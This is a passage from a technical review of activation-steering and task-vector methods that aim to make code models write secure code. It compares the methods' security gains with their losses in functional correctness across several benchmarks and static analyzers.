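SecVecCoder improved all six models, by 17.3 points on average, and beat the earlier methods on five of them. Subtracting the insecure vector alone helped five models and accounted for nearly the whole gain on StarCoder2-3B, so suppressing a learned vulnerable tendency can work even without adding a secure one.

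The improvement generally did not come from the models writing fewer working programs. The share of programs that passed the unit tests rose from 81.2% to 97.2% on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and stayed within 0.2 points of the original on both StarCoder2 models. It fell by 2.0 and 3.6 points on the two DeepSeek models.

The size of the gains is less certain than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues chose the formula and θ on the same 17 scenarios they used for the main results, which favours their method, though they used one setting for all six models. Each scenario counts for almost 6 points, so the average gain is equivalent to about three scenarios changing from complete failure to complete success. Completions at such a low temperature also tend to resemble each other, but SecVecCoder still did better on every model in further tests at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8.

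The choice of θ can matter a lot. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the published relative gains imply a joint rate of about 83.5% at the best tested value, compared with 68.2% at θ = 1.5. A developer would need separate validation tasks to find the best value for a new model.

### Storage, switching off and side effects

For a model whose activations hold 4,096 numbers, a steering vector at one layer has just 4,096 numbers. A sparse autoencoder with eight times that many features has about 268 million numbers in its encoder and decoder, roughly 3% of the size of an 8-billion-parameter model. If the autoencoder keeps only the top k scores, researchers must run the whole encoder at each token to determine which features are active, even if they want to suppress just one.

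SecVecCoder's task vectors come from LoRA, which represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two narrow ones. With Wang and colleagues' settings, each task vector for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix requires 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the matrix. The combined edit needs at most twice that, and adding it to the weights doesn't make the model larger.

Training took 0.7 to 1.8 hours on one GPU, depending on the model. The edited models generated text about as fast as the originals, with an average difference of 0.6%. In the same tests, SVEN's prefix made generation 14 to 24% slower. A feature edit also adds computation during generation, because it has to check the activations before each change.

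Feature edits are easier to switch off than weight edits because they leave the model's weights unchanged. A developer can stop applying them at any point, or suppress only the features for SQL injection. A steering vector, such as the one in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, has the same advantage. A weight edit affects every request once it is merged into the model, and to remove it the developer needs the original weights or the stored task vectors. Keeping the edit as a separate LoRA module makes it easy to detach but adds some computation during generation.

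Suppressing a feature and applying a task vector can both affect more than vulnerable code. A feature for joining strings may be active in both a dangerous SQL command and a harmless greeting, and suppressing it would disturb both. Code that doesn't activate the feature is unaffected, whereas a task vector changes the computation for every token, including in tasks unrelated to security. The CodeGuard+ scenarios don't measure its effect on those tasks.

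Side effects can also include a drop in security. On 12 scenarios from four vulnerability classes outside the training data, SecVecCoder raised the share of StarCoder2-7B's programs that worked from 47.5% to 60.0%, but the average share of working programs that were secure fell from 98.3% to 81.2%. The share of programs that both worked and were secure still rose, from 46.7% to 48.7%.

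## How much functional correctness does steering cost?

Steering can make a model worse at writing working code, either by disturbing the parts of an activation that determine the program's logic or by leading the model to leave out the risky operation.

Steering can noticeably reduce functional correctness even if it only slightly disturbs the model's choice of tokens, because a program works only if nearly all of its tokens are right. Suppose a program has 100 tokens where a wrong choice would break it, and the model chooses correctly 99.5% of the time at each. If the choices are independent, the program works in 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, of cases. If steering lowers the accuracy at each token to 99.3%, the program works in about 50% of cases. Security often depends on only a few tokens, so steering at every token can introduce errors throughout a program while improving security in one or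 two places.

Even a vector that pointed only toward security might not avoid this damage. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* warns that a model's computations are nonlinear, so adding a security vector can unintentionally change other properties. The angle between the security and correctness vectors is also a poor predictor of how steering affects correctness. With SCS-Code, pass@1 rose most on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, where the two vectors were most alike. But it also rose on Llama-3.1-8B, where they were almost perpendicular, and fell on CodeLlama-7B, where the angle was between those two.

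### Leaving out the risky operation

Fu and colleagues steered CodeGen-2.7B with SVEN's secure prefix and gave it the start of a web program that should delete a user's email address from a database. The code below shows a correct and secure call, then the call the model wrote.

```python
# secure and working
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))

# written with SVEN's secure prefix
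cursor.execute("SELECT?", (email,))
```

The model used a question mark as a placeholder, as secure code should, but its command doesn't specify a table. The code gives an attacker nothing to exploit, but it also fails to delete the address from the database. Steering had made the model more likely to write tokens typical of secure code, but those tokens can also appear in code that doesn't work.

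### Why early evaluations found little cost

SVEN's security scenarios had no unit tests, so only HumanEval could reveal a loss of correctness. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (also known as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*), explain that problems like HumanEval's are too simple to provoke vulnerabilities, so nearly all solutions to them count as secure. Because these problems involve no risky operations, HumanEval can show general damage to a model's programming ability, but not whether steering makes the model leave such operations out.

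### SVEN on CodeGuard+

Fu and colleagues measured security and functional correctness on the same programs. They used the published prefix for CodeGen-2.7B, sampled ten completions for each of CodeGuard+'s 91 prompts, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. A program counted as secure in the joint rate only if neither CodeQL nor SonarQube flagged it.

They also compared two ways of choosing tokens. Nucleus sampling draws each token from a small set of likely candidates. Beam sampling develops several candidate programs in parallel.

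| Sampling method | Prefix | pass@1 | Security rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | None | 49.9% | 53.7% | 26.1% |
| Nucleus | Secure | 43.0% | 71.9% | 29.1% |
| Beam | None | 61.4% | 54.1% | 33.8% |
| Beam | Secure | 55.2% | 67.4% | 36.3% |

With nucleus sampling, the prefix raised the security rate by 18 points but the joint rate by only 3. Switching the unsteered model to beam sampling raised the joint rate by 7.7 points. The 3-point gain is probably not due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals extend less than a point on either side. But those intervals only reflect variation between random seeds, and other prompts might give a different result.

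The ranking reversed with constrained decoding. The unsteered model then had a joint rate of 51.3%, and the model with the prefix had 46.3%.

The ranking also reversed on individual prompts. CodeGuard+ has 33 prompts from the nine classes in SVEN's training data. On 11 of them, the prefix lowered the joint rate without lowering the security rate. One prompt is for a web page that greets a user by name, where the risk is cross-site scripting. The prefix raised its security rate from 22.8% to 100% but lowered its joint rate from 18% to 4%. The joint rate fell most, by 74 points, on the email prompt above.

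With the prefix, CodeGen-2.7B produced about one-seventh fewer correct programs on CodeGuard+, an average loss that was unsurprising given the earlier loss of about one-sixth on HumanEval. But the loss on CodeGuard+ was concentrated on certain security tasks, which HumanEval could not have revealed, and on those tasks it could cancel out the improvement in security.

Whether a method is worth this cost depends on how secure the model's working code already is. For any set of programs,

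$$\text{joint rate} = \text{share that works} \times \text{share of working programs that are secure}$$

If steering reduces the share of programs that work by 14%, as it did here, the secure share of working programs must rise by about 16% to keep the joint rate unchanged. A model that starts at 40% has to reach about 47%, but one that starts at 90% would have to exceed 100%, so its joint rate can only fall. The same loss of correctness may therefore be acceptable in an older model but not in a newer one.

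### Four methods on larger benchmarks

Dai and colleagues tested SVEN, SafeCoder, constrained decoding and PromSec, which keeps rewriting the prompt until an analyzer finds no flaw in the code. They applied these methods to open models with 1 to 16 billion parameters and also tested PromSec on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

All the tasks were in Python. Of these, 1,140 came with unit tests from BigCodeBench, a general programming benchmark. Another 1,201 came from the security benchmark SecCodePLT. The researchers had to create tests for these, which they did by having a language model propose inputs and running the benchmark's reference solutions to get the expected outputs. Even GPT-4o fully solved only 8.7% of the SecCodePLT tasks, so the BigCodeBench results are more informative about correctness.

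A program counted toward the joint rate if it passed all its tests and none of three analyzers, CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit, flagged it. SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec all had lower joint rates on BigCodeBench than the original models. Only constrained decoding notably improved the rate, on CodeLlama-7B and Mistral-7B. It had an advantage, though, because the researchers chose its constraints after seeing which weaknesses the analyzers had found in the original model's code.

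A method can improve security and still produce fewer programs that are both secure and correct, as PromSec did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of programs that were secure according to Bandit rose from 75.4% to 84.7%, but the share that passed all tests fell from 50.8% to 31.7%. The share that met both criteria fell from 32.2% to 24.5%.

Dai and colleagues also examined the BigCodeBench tasks that the original models had solved. The table shows how often SVEN produced secure but broken code on these tasks, split by whether the original program was secure.

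| Model | Original worked but was insecure | Original worked and was secure |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 18.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 2.6% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3% | 59.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.3% | 72.5% |

SVEN broke between a third and nearly three quarters of the programs that were already secure and working. These programs had no detected flaw to remove, so much of the loss probably comes from general damage to the model, although the steered model may sometimes have left out an operation that the original handled safely. The table counts only losses, and a steered model may also solve tasks the original could not. But the overall pass rate fell with most methods, so any new successes with those methods did not make up for the losses.

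The researchers then manually inspected cases where DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's original program worked but was insecure, and the new one counted as secure but failed its tests. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Programs | Risky code removed | Nonsense text | Unrelated to the task | Flaw missed by the analyzers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
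| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Constrained decoding | 31 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Omission was the most common failure for all four methods, so it isn't unique to steering. In one case, constrained decoding left only the imports and the first line of the function. Some of SVEN's nonsense outputs repeated a word.

### How much the analyzers disagreed

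CodeQL rated nearly all the programs as secure, including those from the original models, so a method had almost no room to show an improvement. For most models, Bearer and Bandit gave security rates about 25 points lower than CodeQL's. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with SafeCoder on BigCodeBench, the rate was 98.8% with CodeQL, 74.8% with Bandit and 65.4% with Bearer.

Whether a method appeared to help even depended on the analyzer. On Mistral-7B, SVEN, SafeCoder and constrained decoding all made the code less secure when measured with Bandit, but only constrained decoding did when measured with Bearer.

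To find out which tools were right, Dai and colleagues checked programs that Mistral-7B had written with SVEN. They describe a sample of 44, but their published counts add up to 42 programs, half of them vulnerable. They also tested two large language models as detectors.

| Detector | Vulnerable programs found, of 21 | Secure programs wrongly flagged, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
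| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL would have given these programs a security rate of 95%, when the true figure was 50%. Llama-3.3-70B found every vulnerability only because it flagged every program. Combining several analyzers reduces missed flaws but increases false alarms, so a joint rate based on all of them could be too low or too high.

Manual review doesn't always settle whether code is vulnerable either. In one program, CodeQL did not flag a line that runs a shell script chosen by the user, which the researchers classify as command injection. But the task was to write a function that runs a given script, so a reviewer could reasonably argue that the line does what the task required.

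### The 2026 audit

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested the published versions of SVEN on CodeGen and SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B, along with PromSec on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It used CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark whose unit tests check both function and security. The percentages below are shares of all requested outputs. SVEN returned nothing for about a fifth of these, and SafeCoder for about a quarter.

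| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Secure according to Bandit | Did not run properly | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 46.0% | 5.8% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 37.0% | 3.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 60.0% | 13.3% |

Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analyzers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. This exaggerates the analyzers' errors, because it compares the share of programs that are secure with the share that are both secure and working. CodeQL isn't wrong when it finds no vulnerability in a program that crashes. The comparison does show that a security rate can be a poor measure of how much code is usable.

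The three methods ranked in the same order on the unit tests as on CodeQL, but PromSec's lead over SVEN shrank from 32 points to 7.5. The audit also reports a consensus rate, the share of programs that pass the unit tests and satisfy CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o. SafeCoder beats SVEN on this measure, 10.2% to 7.0%. But all three methods have higher consensus rates than unit-test pass rates, which is impossible if every program had to pass those tests. The order of SVEN and SafeCoder is therefore uncertain.

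The audit's main results can't show how much the methods reduce correctness, because they include no unsteered models and CodeGen was weak at programming even without a prefix. The audit's test of different prompts also lacks an unsteered comparison. When the researchers reworded the comments as a beginner's informal questions, the share of SVEN's programs that passed the tests fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the unsteered model might have been just as sensitive to the rewording.

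Unit tests can also be too strict. One task was to write a function that creates an encryption key. PromSec's code generated a suitable key but failed because it was a script without the function the tests called, a problem a developer could fix in a minute.

Dai and colleagues propose a score that gives partial credit to such programs. An insecure program scores zero, and a secure one that passes a share p of its tests scores

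$$\frac{e^{p}-1}{e-1}$$

so passing half the tests earns about 0.38. With PromSec, GPT-4o's joint rate on BigCodeBench fell from 37.7% to 35.6%, but its average on this score barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.7%. Most of the lost programs may therefore have been close to working. (A script without the required function would still score zero if every test calls that function.)

### What the steering papers report

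Several steering papers report little loss of correctness, or even a gain. How much this means depends on the tasks they used.

| Method | Reported change in pass@1 | Test | Security-relevant tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | −2.3 to +1.1 points | HumanEval | No |
| Mixture of corrections | −0.6 to +4.3 points | HumanEval | No |
| SCS-Code | −2.4 to +4.1 points | CodeGuard+, 91 prompts | Yes |
| SecVecCoder | Losses of up to 3.6 points, and a gain of 16.0 on one model | CodeGuard+, 17 prompts | Yes |

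The results for SCS-Code and SecVecCoder are the strongest evidence that steering doesn't have to reduce correctness much. A model that left out the risky operation in these tasks would usually have failed the unit tests, yet pass rates mostly held steady or rose. THEA's reported security gains are harder to interpret because they come from CyberSecEval, which has no unit tests, as Dai and colleagues point out. CyberSecEval's detector also found only 79% of the flaws that human reviewers identified, according to de Moura and colleagues.

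The favourable results also apply only at the strengths the researchers chose. SCS-Code raised Llama-3.1-8B's pass@1 at a strength of 1 but lowered it at 3. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* concludes that the training method, the way of combining the vectors and the strength all need tuning. Yan and Yao tried strengths from 1 to 10 standard deviations, but they also steer toward correctness, as the next section explains.

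### What a fair test needs

A fair test checks the same output for functional correctness and security, on tasks that involve a risky operation, as *CWEval* (2025) does. De Moura and colleagues explain that each of its tasks has two reference solutions, one that passes only the functional test and one that passes both tests. The pair shows that a secure solution exists and that the security test distinguishes it from an insecure one.

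The steered and unsteered models should be tested on the same tasks with the same sampling method, because beam sampling alone changed CodeGen's joint rate more than SVEN's prefix did. Every requested output should count, including duplicates and empty ones. Tessa and colleagues recommend reporting refusals, broken programs and insecure programs separately, with results for each vulnerability class. Reporting this way would have shown that almost nothing worked for the greeting page, despite its perfect security rate.

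Researchers need to choose the steering strength on tasks that they don't use for the final results. Because steering may remain active while a developer works on unrelated code, researchers should also measure its effect on ordinary programming tasks. HumanEval is useful for this, as long as they don't treat its score as evidence about security tasks.

Where the security check relies on analyzers, manually reviewing a sample can show how often they miss flaws or raise false alarms. Running an attack on each program avoids these errors, but *CWEval* has only 119 tasks, so SCS-Code's gains there amount to solving one to four more tasks.

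## Can security and correctness be steered at the same time?

A vector that steers a model toward secure code may also make the code less correct. Yan and Yao tried to offset this with a second vector that steers the model toward correct code. Their method, DuoSteer, adds each vector at its own set of attention heads and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses separate vectors, heads and strengths for each vulnerability class, so a developer would have to know which type of vulnerability a task is likely to produce. They developed it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

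### Where the pairs came from

Yan and Yao took the tasks for their 9,342 pairs from four existing collections. All the secure programs came from an ordinary prompt, while the vulnerable ones came from either that prompt or a second one asking for a flaw.

| Class | Pairs from the ordinary prompt | Pairs across both prompts | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-22, path traversal | 1,344 | 1,813 | 70 |
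| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 1,723 | 2,229 | 51 |
| CWE-94, code injection | 400 | 467 | 51 |
| CWE-295, certificate validation | 393 | 251 | 51 |
| CWE-502, unsafe deserialization | 400 | 322 | 51 |

The second prompt was necessary because the model seldom wrote code injection or unsafe deserialization flaws when asked normally. On the test tasks, which come from a different benchmark, it wrote them more than half the time. The test therefore shows how well the vectors work on tasks quite unlike those used to build them.

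### Readable heads and influential heads

The probes mentioned earlier, which were 71 to 87% accurate, read the residual stream at a whole layer. Yan and Yao also trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, using the head's average output over a program. Probes on 960 heads reached at least 65% accuracy for certificate validation. None did for path traversal, although secure and vulnerable programs were still separable in the residual stream. Each head may carry only a little of that information, which becomes readable once the layers add their outputs together.

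To find the heads that influence the model's choice, the researchers silenced one head at a time by setting its output to zero. The model didn't generate anything in this test. They fed it the ordinary prompt followed by a finished program and recorded the probability it gave each token. If $L$ is the average log-probability per token, the model's preference for the secure program in a pair is

$$m = L(\text{secure program}) - L(\text{vulnerable program})$$

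and the effect of a head is

$$\Delta = m_{\text{head silenced}} - m_{\text{normal}}$$

averaged over many pairs. Suppose that the secure program normally has an average log-probability of −0.50 and the vulnerable one −0.60, so m is 0.10. If silencing a head changes these to −0.56 and −0.58, m drops to 0.02 and Δ is −0.08. That head was helping the model prefer secure code.

A head's probe accuracy did not predict its influence. The rank correlation between the two was close to zero in every class, between −0.072 and 0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1. In each class, Yan and Yao tested the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, and the most influential of these ranked between about 65th and 250th for accuracy.

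This is understandable because the probes read finished programs. Many heads may encode a call such as `yaml.load` once it is in the text. A head that attends to the import line might have done more to determine the call, but that line can be identical in both programs, which leaves the probe little to detect.

However, the near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment silenced only the top quarter of the ranking, leaving out the other 768 heads, and this kind of restriction tends to hide a correlation. The calculation also used the signed effect, so the correlation could be zero even if the most readable heads were all influential, with half promoting secure code and half promoting vulnerable code.

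Silencing heads one at a time can mislead too. If two heads do the same job, silencing only one may change nothing because the other takes over. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) warns that ranking components by their individual effects can miss mechanisms that appear only when researchers test combinations. Yan and Yao acknowledge that they didn't measure such interactions.

Work on other behaviours supports the distinction between readable and influential components. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe's direction into sparse autoencoder features. Removing the whole direction changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, but removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed it on only 6.8%. Removing 16 features chosen for both alignment and strong activation had about two thirds of the full effect, so the probe was still useful when combined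 with information about activation strength.

Probes that score higher may also be a better guide to which directions will steer a model. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied models that change their answers under pressure. In two models, directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on this behaviour, while in a third, a direction that scored 0.778 reduced it by 4.8 percentage points. This comparison covers only three models. In speech recognition, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy with the benefit of steering at each layer and found a rank correlation of 0.004 in one setting and 0.64 in another.

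*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison of ways to choose heads. The researchers steered three general-purpose models toward refusing requests, giving more critical feedback or writing in verse. One way they chose heads was activation patching, applied to one head at a time. The table gives the average share of responses that showed the intended behaviour and remained fluent and relevant. The right-hand column covers only difference-in-means vectors, the kind DuoSteer uses, and was calculated from the published results.

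| How the heads were chosen | All three steering methods | Difference in means only |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 40% | 51% |
| Probe accuracy | 34% | 37% |
| Silencing each head | 26% | 41% |
| At random | 27% | 32% |

Overall, silencing was no better than choosing at random, which would be a problem for DuoSteer. With difference-in-means vectors, silencing did slightly better than probes. Patching was clearly best in both columns, so DuoSteer may not be using the most influential heads. Yan and Yao suggest patching as a refinement.

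### Building the correctness vector

The security vector is the usual difference in means, computed separately for each head. To get a correctness vector, Yan and Yao compared working programs with broken ones, all of which CodeQL had rated as secure.

If the working programs had used a safe loader and the broken ones an unsafe loader, the vector would have included the difference between the loaders. Using only secure programs keeps that difference out, at least as far as CodeQL can detect it. The researchers then silenced heads again, this time to find the ones that influence correctness. *COMPASS* (2026) uses a similar method for reasoning tasks. It finds a direction that separates a model's correct attempts from its incorrect ones, then steers only the few heads that carry this direction to the output.

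The original pairs contained too few programs that were both secure and correct, so Yan and Yao steered the model with the security vector alone and collected the secure programs it wrote. This gave about 400 correctness pairs per class. The steering may have caused the errors in many of the incorrect programs. If so, the correctness vector partly corrects for damage done by the security vector, which would make it well suited to DuoSteer but less useful by itself. GPT-4.1 judged correctness throughout, so the vector may also reflect that model's biases.

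### The two-vector update

At each token, DuoSteer changes the output $\mathbf{z}$ of a head as follows:

$$\mathbf{z} \leftarrow \mathbf{z} + \alpha_s\, g_s\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_s}{\boldsymbol{\sigma}} + \alpha_c\, g_c\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_c}{\boldsymbol{\sigma}}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_s$ is the head's security vector and $\mathbf{v}_c$ its correctness vector, with strengths $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$. $g_s$ is 1 if the head is selected for security and 0 otherwise, and $g_c$ is defined the same way for correctness. A head selected for both receives both vectors. $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of each number in the head's output, which measures how much that number normally varies.

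For cross-site scripting, the best setting used 32 heads for security and 32 for correctness, with 10 heads in both sets, $\alpha_s = 2$ and $\alpha_c = 3$. Across vulnerability classes, the overlap ranged from 2 of 32 heads for certificate validation to 25 of 64 for unsafe deserialization. The two classes with the largest overlap, unsafe deserialization and cross-site scripting, also improved most, so steering separate heads can't be the only reason DuoSteer works.

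The paper describes a strength of α as a shift of about α standard deviations, but the printed formula doesn't do this. It divides the average difference between secure and vulnerable programs by the standard deviation, so for a given difference it adds the most to the numbers that normally vary least. Suppose α = 1 and one number in a head's output differs by 0.05 on average between secure and vulnerable programs. If that number has a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula adds 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, which is five standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the formula adds 0.1, or a fifth of a standard deviation.

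*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an earlier method for making models more truthful, multiplies by σ instead, after scaling the direction to a length of 1, so α counts standard deviations. *IDEEA* (2026) also normalises its vector before multiplying by σ. The mismatch doesn't invalidate DuoSteer's results, because the researchers chose α by trying several values. But someone who implements the printed formula could get different steering from someone who follows the description, and the strengths of 1 to 10 that Yan and Yao tried may not be standard deviations.

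They also tried steering with the probes' own directions instead of the difference in means. At the same settings, the probe directions gave a lower combined score in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was cross-site scripting at heads selected by probes, where the probe directions scored 43.4 and the difference in means scored 42.4. The difference in means also did better in the truthfulness experiments, raising a combined score for true and informative answers from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe direction raised it to only 34.8%. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a read/write dissociation, meaning that the best direction for detecting a property isn't the best one for changing it.

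### Results by class

Each cell below gives the vulnerability rate (V), the correctness rate (C) and the score C(1 − V), all in percent. The score is not the joint rate. The middle column shows results for the security vector alone, applied at the heads selected by silencing.

| Class | Original model | Security vector alone | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-22, path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 / 48.9 | 27.1 / 54.3 / 39.6 | 30.0 / 61.4 / 43.0 |
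| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 / 40.7 | 17.6 / 78.4 / 64.6 | 3.9 / 82.3 / 79.1 |
| CWE-94, code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 / 12.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 / 6.5 | 37.2 / 27.5 / 17.2 |
| CWE-295, certificate validation | 5.9 / 41.2 / 38.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 / 56.0 | 7.8 / 60.8 / 56.0 |
| CWE-502, unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 58.8 / 20.8 | 19.6 / 54.9 / 44.1 | 0.0 / 94.1 / 94.1 |
| Average | 41.9 / 57.7 / 32.3 | 21.1 / 51.6 / 42.2 | 15.8 / 65.2 / 57.9 |

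The security vector alone halved the average vulnerability rate but reduced correctness in four of the five classes. The problem was clearest for code injection, where fewer programs were vulnerable but only one in ten did what the task required.

DuoSteer's best result is on unsafe deserialization, where CodeQL flagged none of the 51 programs and the judge accepted 48 of them, up from 30. On path traversal, DuoSteer removed two vulnerable programs out of 70 but lost eight correct ones, and the score fell from 48.9 to 43.0. On certificate validation, the correctness vector didn't change either rate. The security vector had already raised correctness there by almost 20 points, but one more program was vulnerable than before, so the vector evidently changed something other than security.

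The average vulnerability rate across the five classes fell by 26.1 points. The paper's abstract gives 26.9, which is what you get if you count the 1.9-point rise on certificate validation as a fall. The abstract's average gain in correctness, 7.5 points, matches the table. Unsafe deserialization and cross-site scripting account for nearly nine tenths of the net fall in vulnerability, so the average doesn't describe any of the five classes well. DuoSteer scored higher than both fine-tuning and prompting with security hints in every class.

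### Which part of the method helps?

Selecting heads by silencing them rather than by probe accuracy increased the security vector's average reduction in the vulnerability rate from 8.8 to 20.8 points. This difference is 12.0 points in the paper's results table, but its introduction reports 14.6. C(1 − V) rose by an average of 9.8 points with either selection method, because steering the more influential heads also reduced correctness more. Adding the vector to the residual stream at a single layer raised C(1 − V) slightly more, by 11.3 points.

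Finding influential heads therefore didn't by itself improve the balance between security and correctness. The big improvement came from adding the second vector, which raised the average gain to 25.5 points. Yan and Yao don't report results for the correctness vector alone, or for both vectors at heads chosen by probes or in a single layer, so it's unclear how much DuoSteer depends on finding the right heads.

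Their random controls don't settle this either. They say that a random direction and a random set of heads both failed to reduce vulnerability, but give no figures. They expected random heads to fail because a random set would almost never include an influential head, but 64 heads drawn at random from 1,024 would include, on average, four of any given 64. Random heads can also work well. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered a random 3% of heads in one model and reached a 100% success rate on critical feedback.

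### Why one combined vector fails

A simpler approach is to compare secure, correct programs with vulnerable, incorrect ones and use the difference as a single vector. Yan and Yao tested this, choosing the best setting for each class.

| Class | Vulnerability rate, original | Vulnerability rate, combined vector | C(1 − V), original | C(1 − V), combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-22 | 32.9% | 40.0% | 48.9 | 33.4 |
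| CWE-79 | 54.9% | 49.0% | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| CWE-94 | 51.0% | 55.0% | 12.5 | 10.6 |
| CWE-295 | 5.9% | 13.7% | 38.8 | 35.6 |
| CWE-502 | 64.7% | 49.0% | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The combined vector did not change the average score, and it made the code more vulnerable in three classes. If the effects of security and correctness are additive, this vector is roughly $\mathbf{v}_s + \mathbf{v}_c$. It has a single strength, so the ratio between the two parts is fixed, and both parts are applied to the same heads. With separate vectors, the researchers could keep $\alpha_c$ at 3 and set $\alpha_s$ to 2 for cross-site scripting and 5 for certificate validation.

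The two vectors can also partly cancel when added. If $\mathbf{v}_s$ is (1, 0) and $\mathbf{v}_c$ is (−0.2, 1), their sum is (0.8, 1), which moves the model 20% less toward security. On unsafe deserialization, however, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular, so cancellation was too small to explain why the combined vector left 49.0% of programs vulnerable, compared with 19.6% for the security vector alone. Programs that are both vulnerable and incorrect may differ from secure, correct ones in many other ways, such as being unfinished, and the combined vector would include those differences.

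DuoSteer also had more chances to find a good setting. The researchers tried four numbers of heads and five strengths, which gives 20 combinations for one vector and up to 400 for two.

### How reliable are the gains?

With 51 tasks in a class, a single program changes a rate by 2 percentage points. For a rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points in each direction. The results above come from settings chosen as the best of many on the same tasks, which favours settings that scored well by chance.

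Yan and Yao acknowledge this and also chose settings on a separate set of 100 pairs per class. In another check, they sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead of using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The table gives C(1 − V) for each test.

| Class | Original, greedy | DuoSteer, tuned on the test tasks | DuoSteer, tuned on separate pairs | Original, sampled | DuoSteer, sampled |
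|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-22 | 48.9 | 43.0 | 42.0 | 38.2 | 42.0 |
| CWE-79 | 40.7 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 26.1 | 74.1 |
| CWE-94 | 12.5 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 6.3 | 14.4 |
| CWE-295 | 38.8 | 56.0 | 49.8 | 29.1 | 51.2 |
| CWE-502 | 20.8 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 9.7 | 39.6 |

Tuning on separate pairs reduced the average gain from 25.5 to 22.7 points, so most of the gain wasn't due to a lucky choice of settings. DuoSteer still beat the original model in four of the five classes, but its lead on code injection was only 0.9 points, which is less than one program adds to the score.

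Switching from greedy decoding to sampling made a bigger difference, lowering DuoSteer's score on unsafe deserialization from 94.1 to 39.6. The original model also did much worse with sampling, so steering was still a clear improvement, but the near-perfect result holds only for greedy decoding. On path traversal, DuoSteer did slightly better than the original model with sampling, though the difference was well within chance.

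The researchers repeatedly resampled the test tasks to estimate whether the results could be due to chance. With greedy decoding, the gains on cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialization were very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The gain on certificate validation (p = 0.04) would not be significant after correcting for five tests, and its interval ran from −1.9 to 37.1 points. The gain on code injection (p = 0.12) and the loss on path traversal could easily be due to chance. These calculations don't correct for tuning on the test tasks.

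Another problem is that C(1 − V) assumes correctness and security are independent. The published rates bound the true joint rate, and these bounds are calculated below from the number of programs in each class.

| Class | Possible joint rate, original | Possible joint rate, DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-22 | 40.0 to 67.1% | 31.4 to 61.4% |
| CWE-79 | 35.3 to 45.1% | 78.4 to 82.4% |
| CWE-94 | 0 to 25.5% | 0 to 27.5% |
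| CWE-295 | 35.3 to 41.2% | 52.9 to 60.8% |
| CWE-502 | 0 to 35.3% | 94.1% |

In three classes, the share of programs that were both correct and secure must have risen on these tasks, however the two properties overlap. It rose by at least 58.8 points for unsafe deserialization, 33.3 for cross-site scripting and 11.8 for certificate validation. For path traversal and code injection, the separate rates for correctness and security are compatible with either a gain or a loss. Yan and Yao labelled every program for both properties, so they could have counted the programs that had both.

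Even these limits depend on the judge. The next table gives the pass rates before and after steering for the three classes with unit tests.

| Class | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-79 | 86.3% → 78.4% | 78.4% → 74.5% |
| CWE-94 | 43.1% → 51.0% | 35.4% → 52.1% |
| CWE-502 | 62.7% → 88.2% | 38.0% → 56.9% |

The gain on unsafe deserialization was 25.5 points when measured with unit tests and 35.3 when measured with the judge. Certificate validation has no unit tests, and this lack matters most for that class because its entire improvement was in correctness.

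### The replication on Qwen

Yan and Yao repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, collecting new pairs from that model and selecting new heads.

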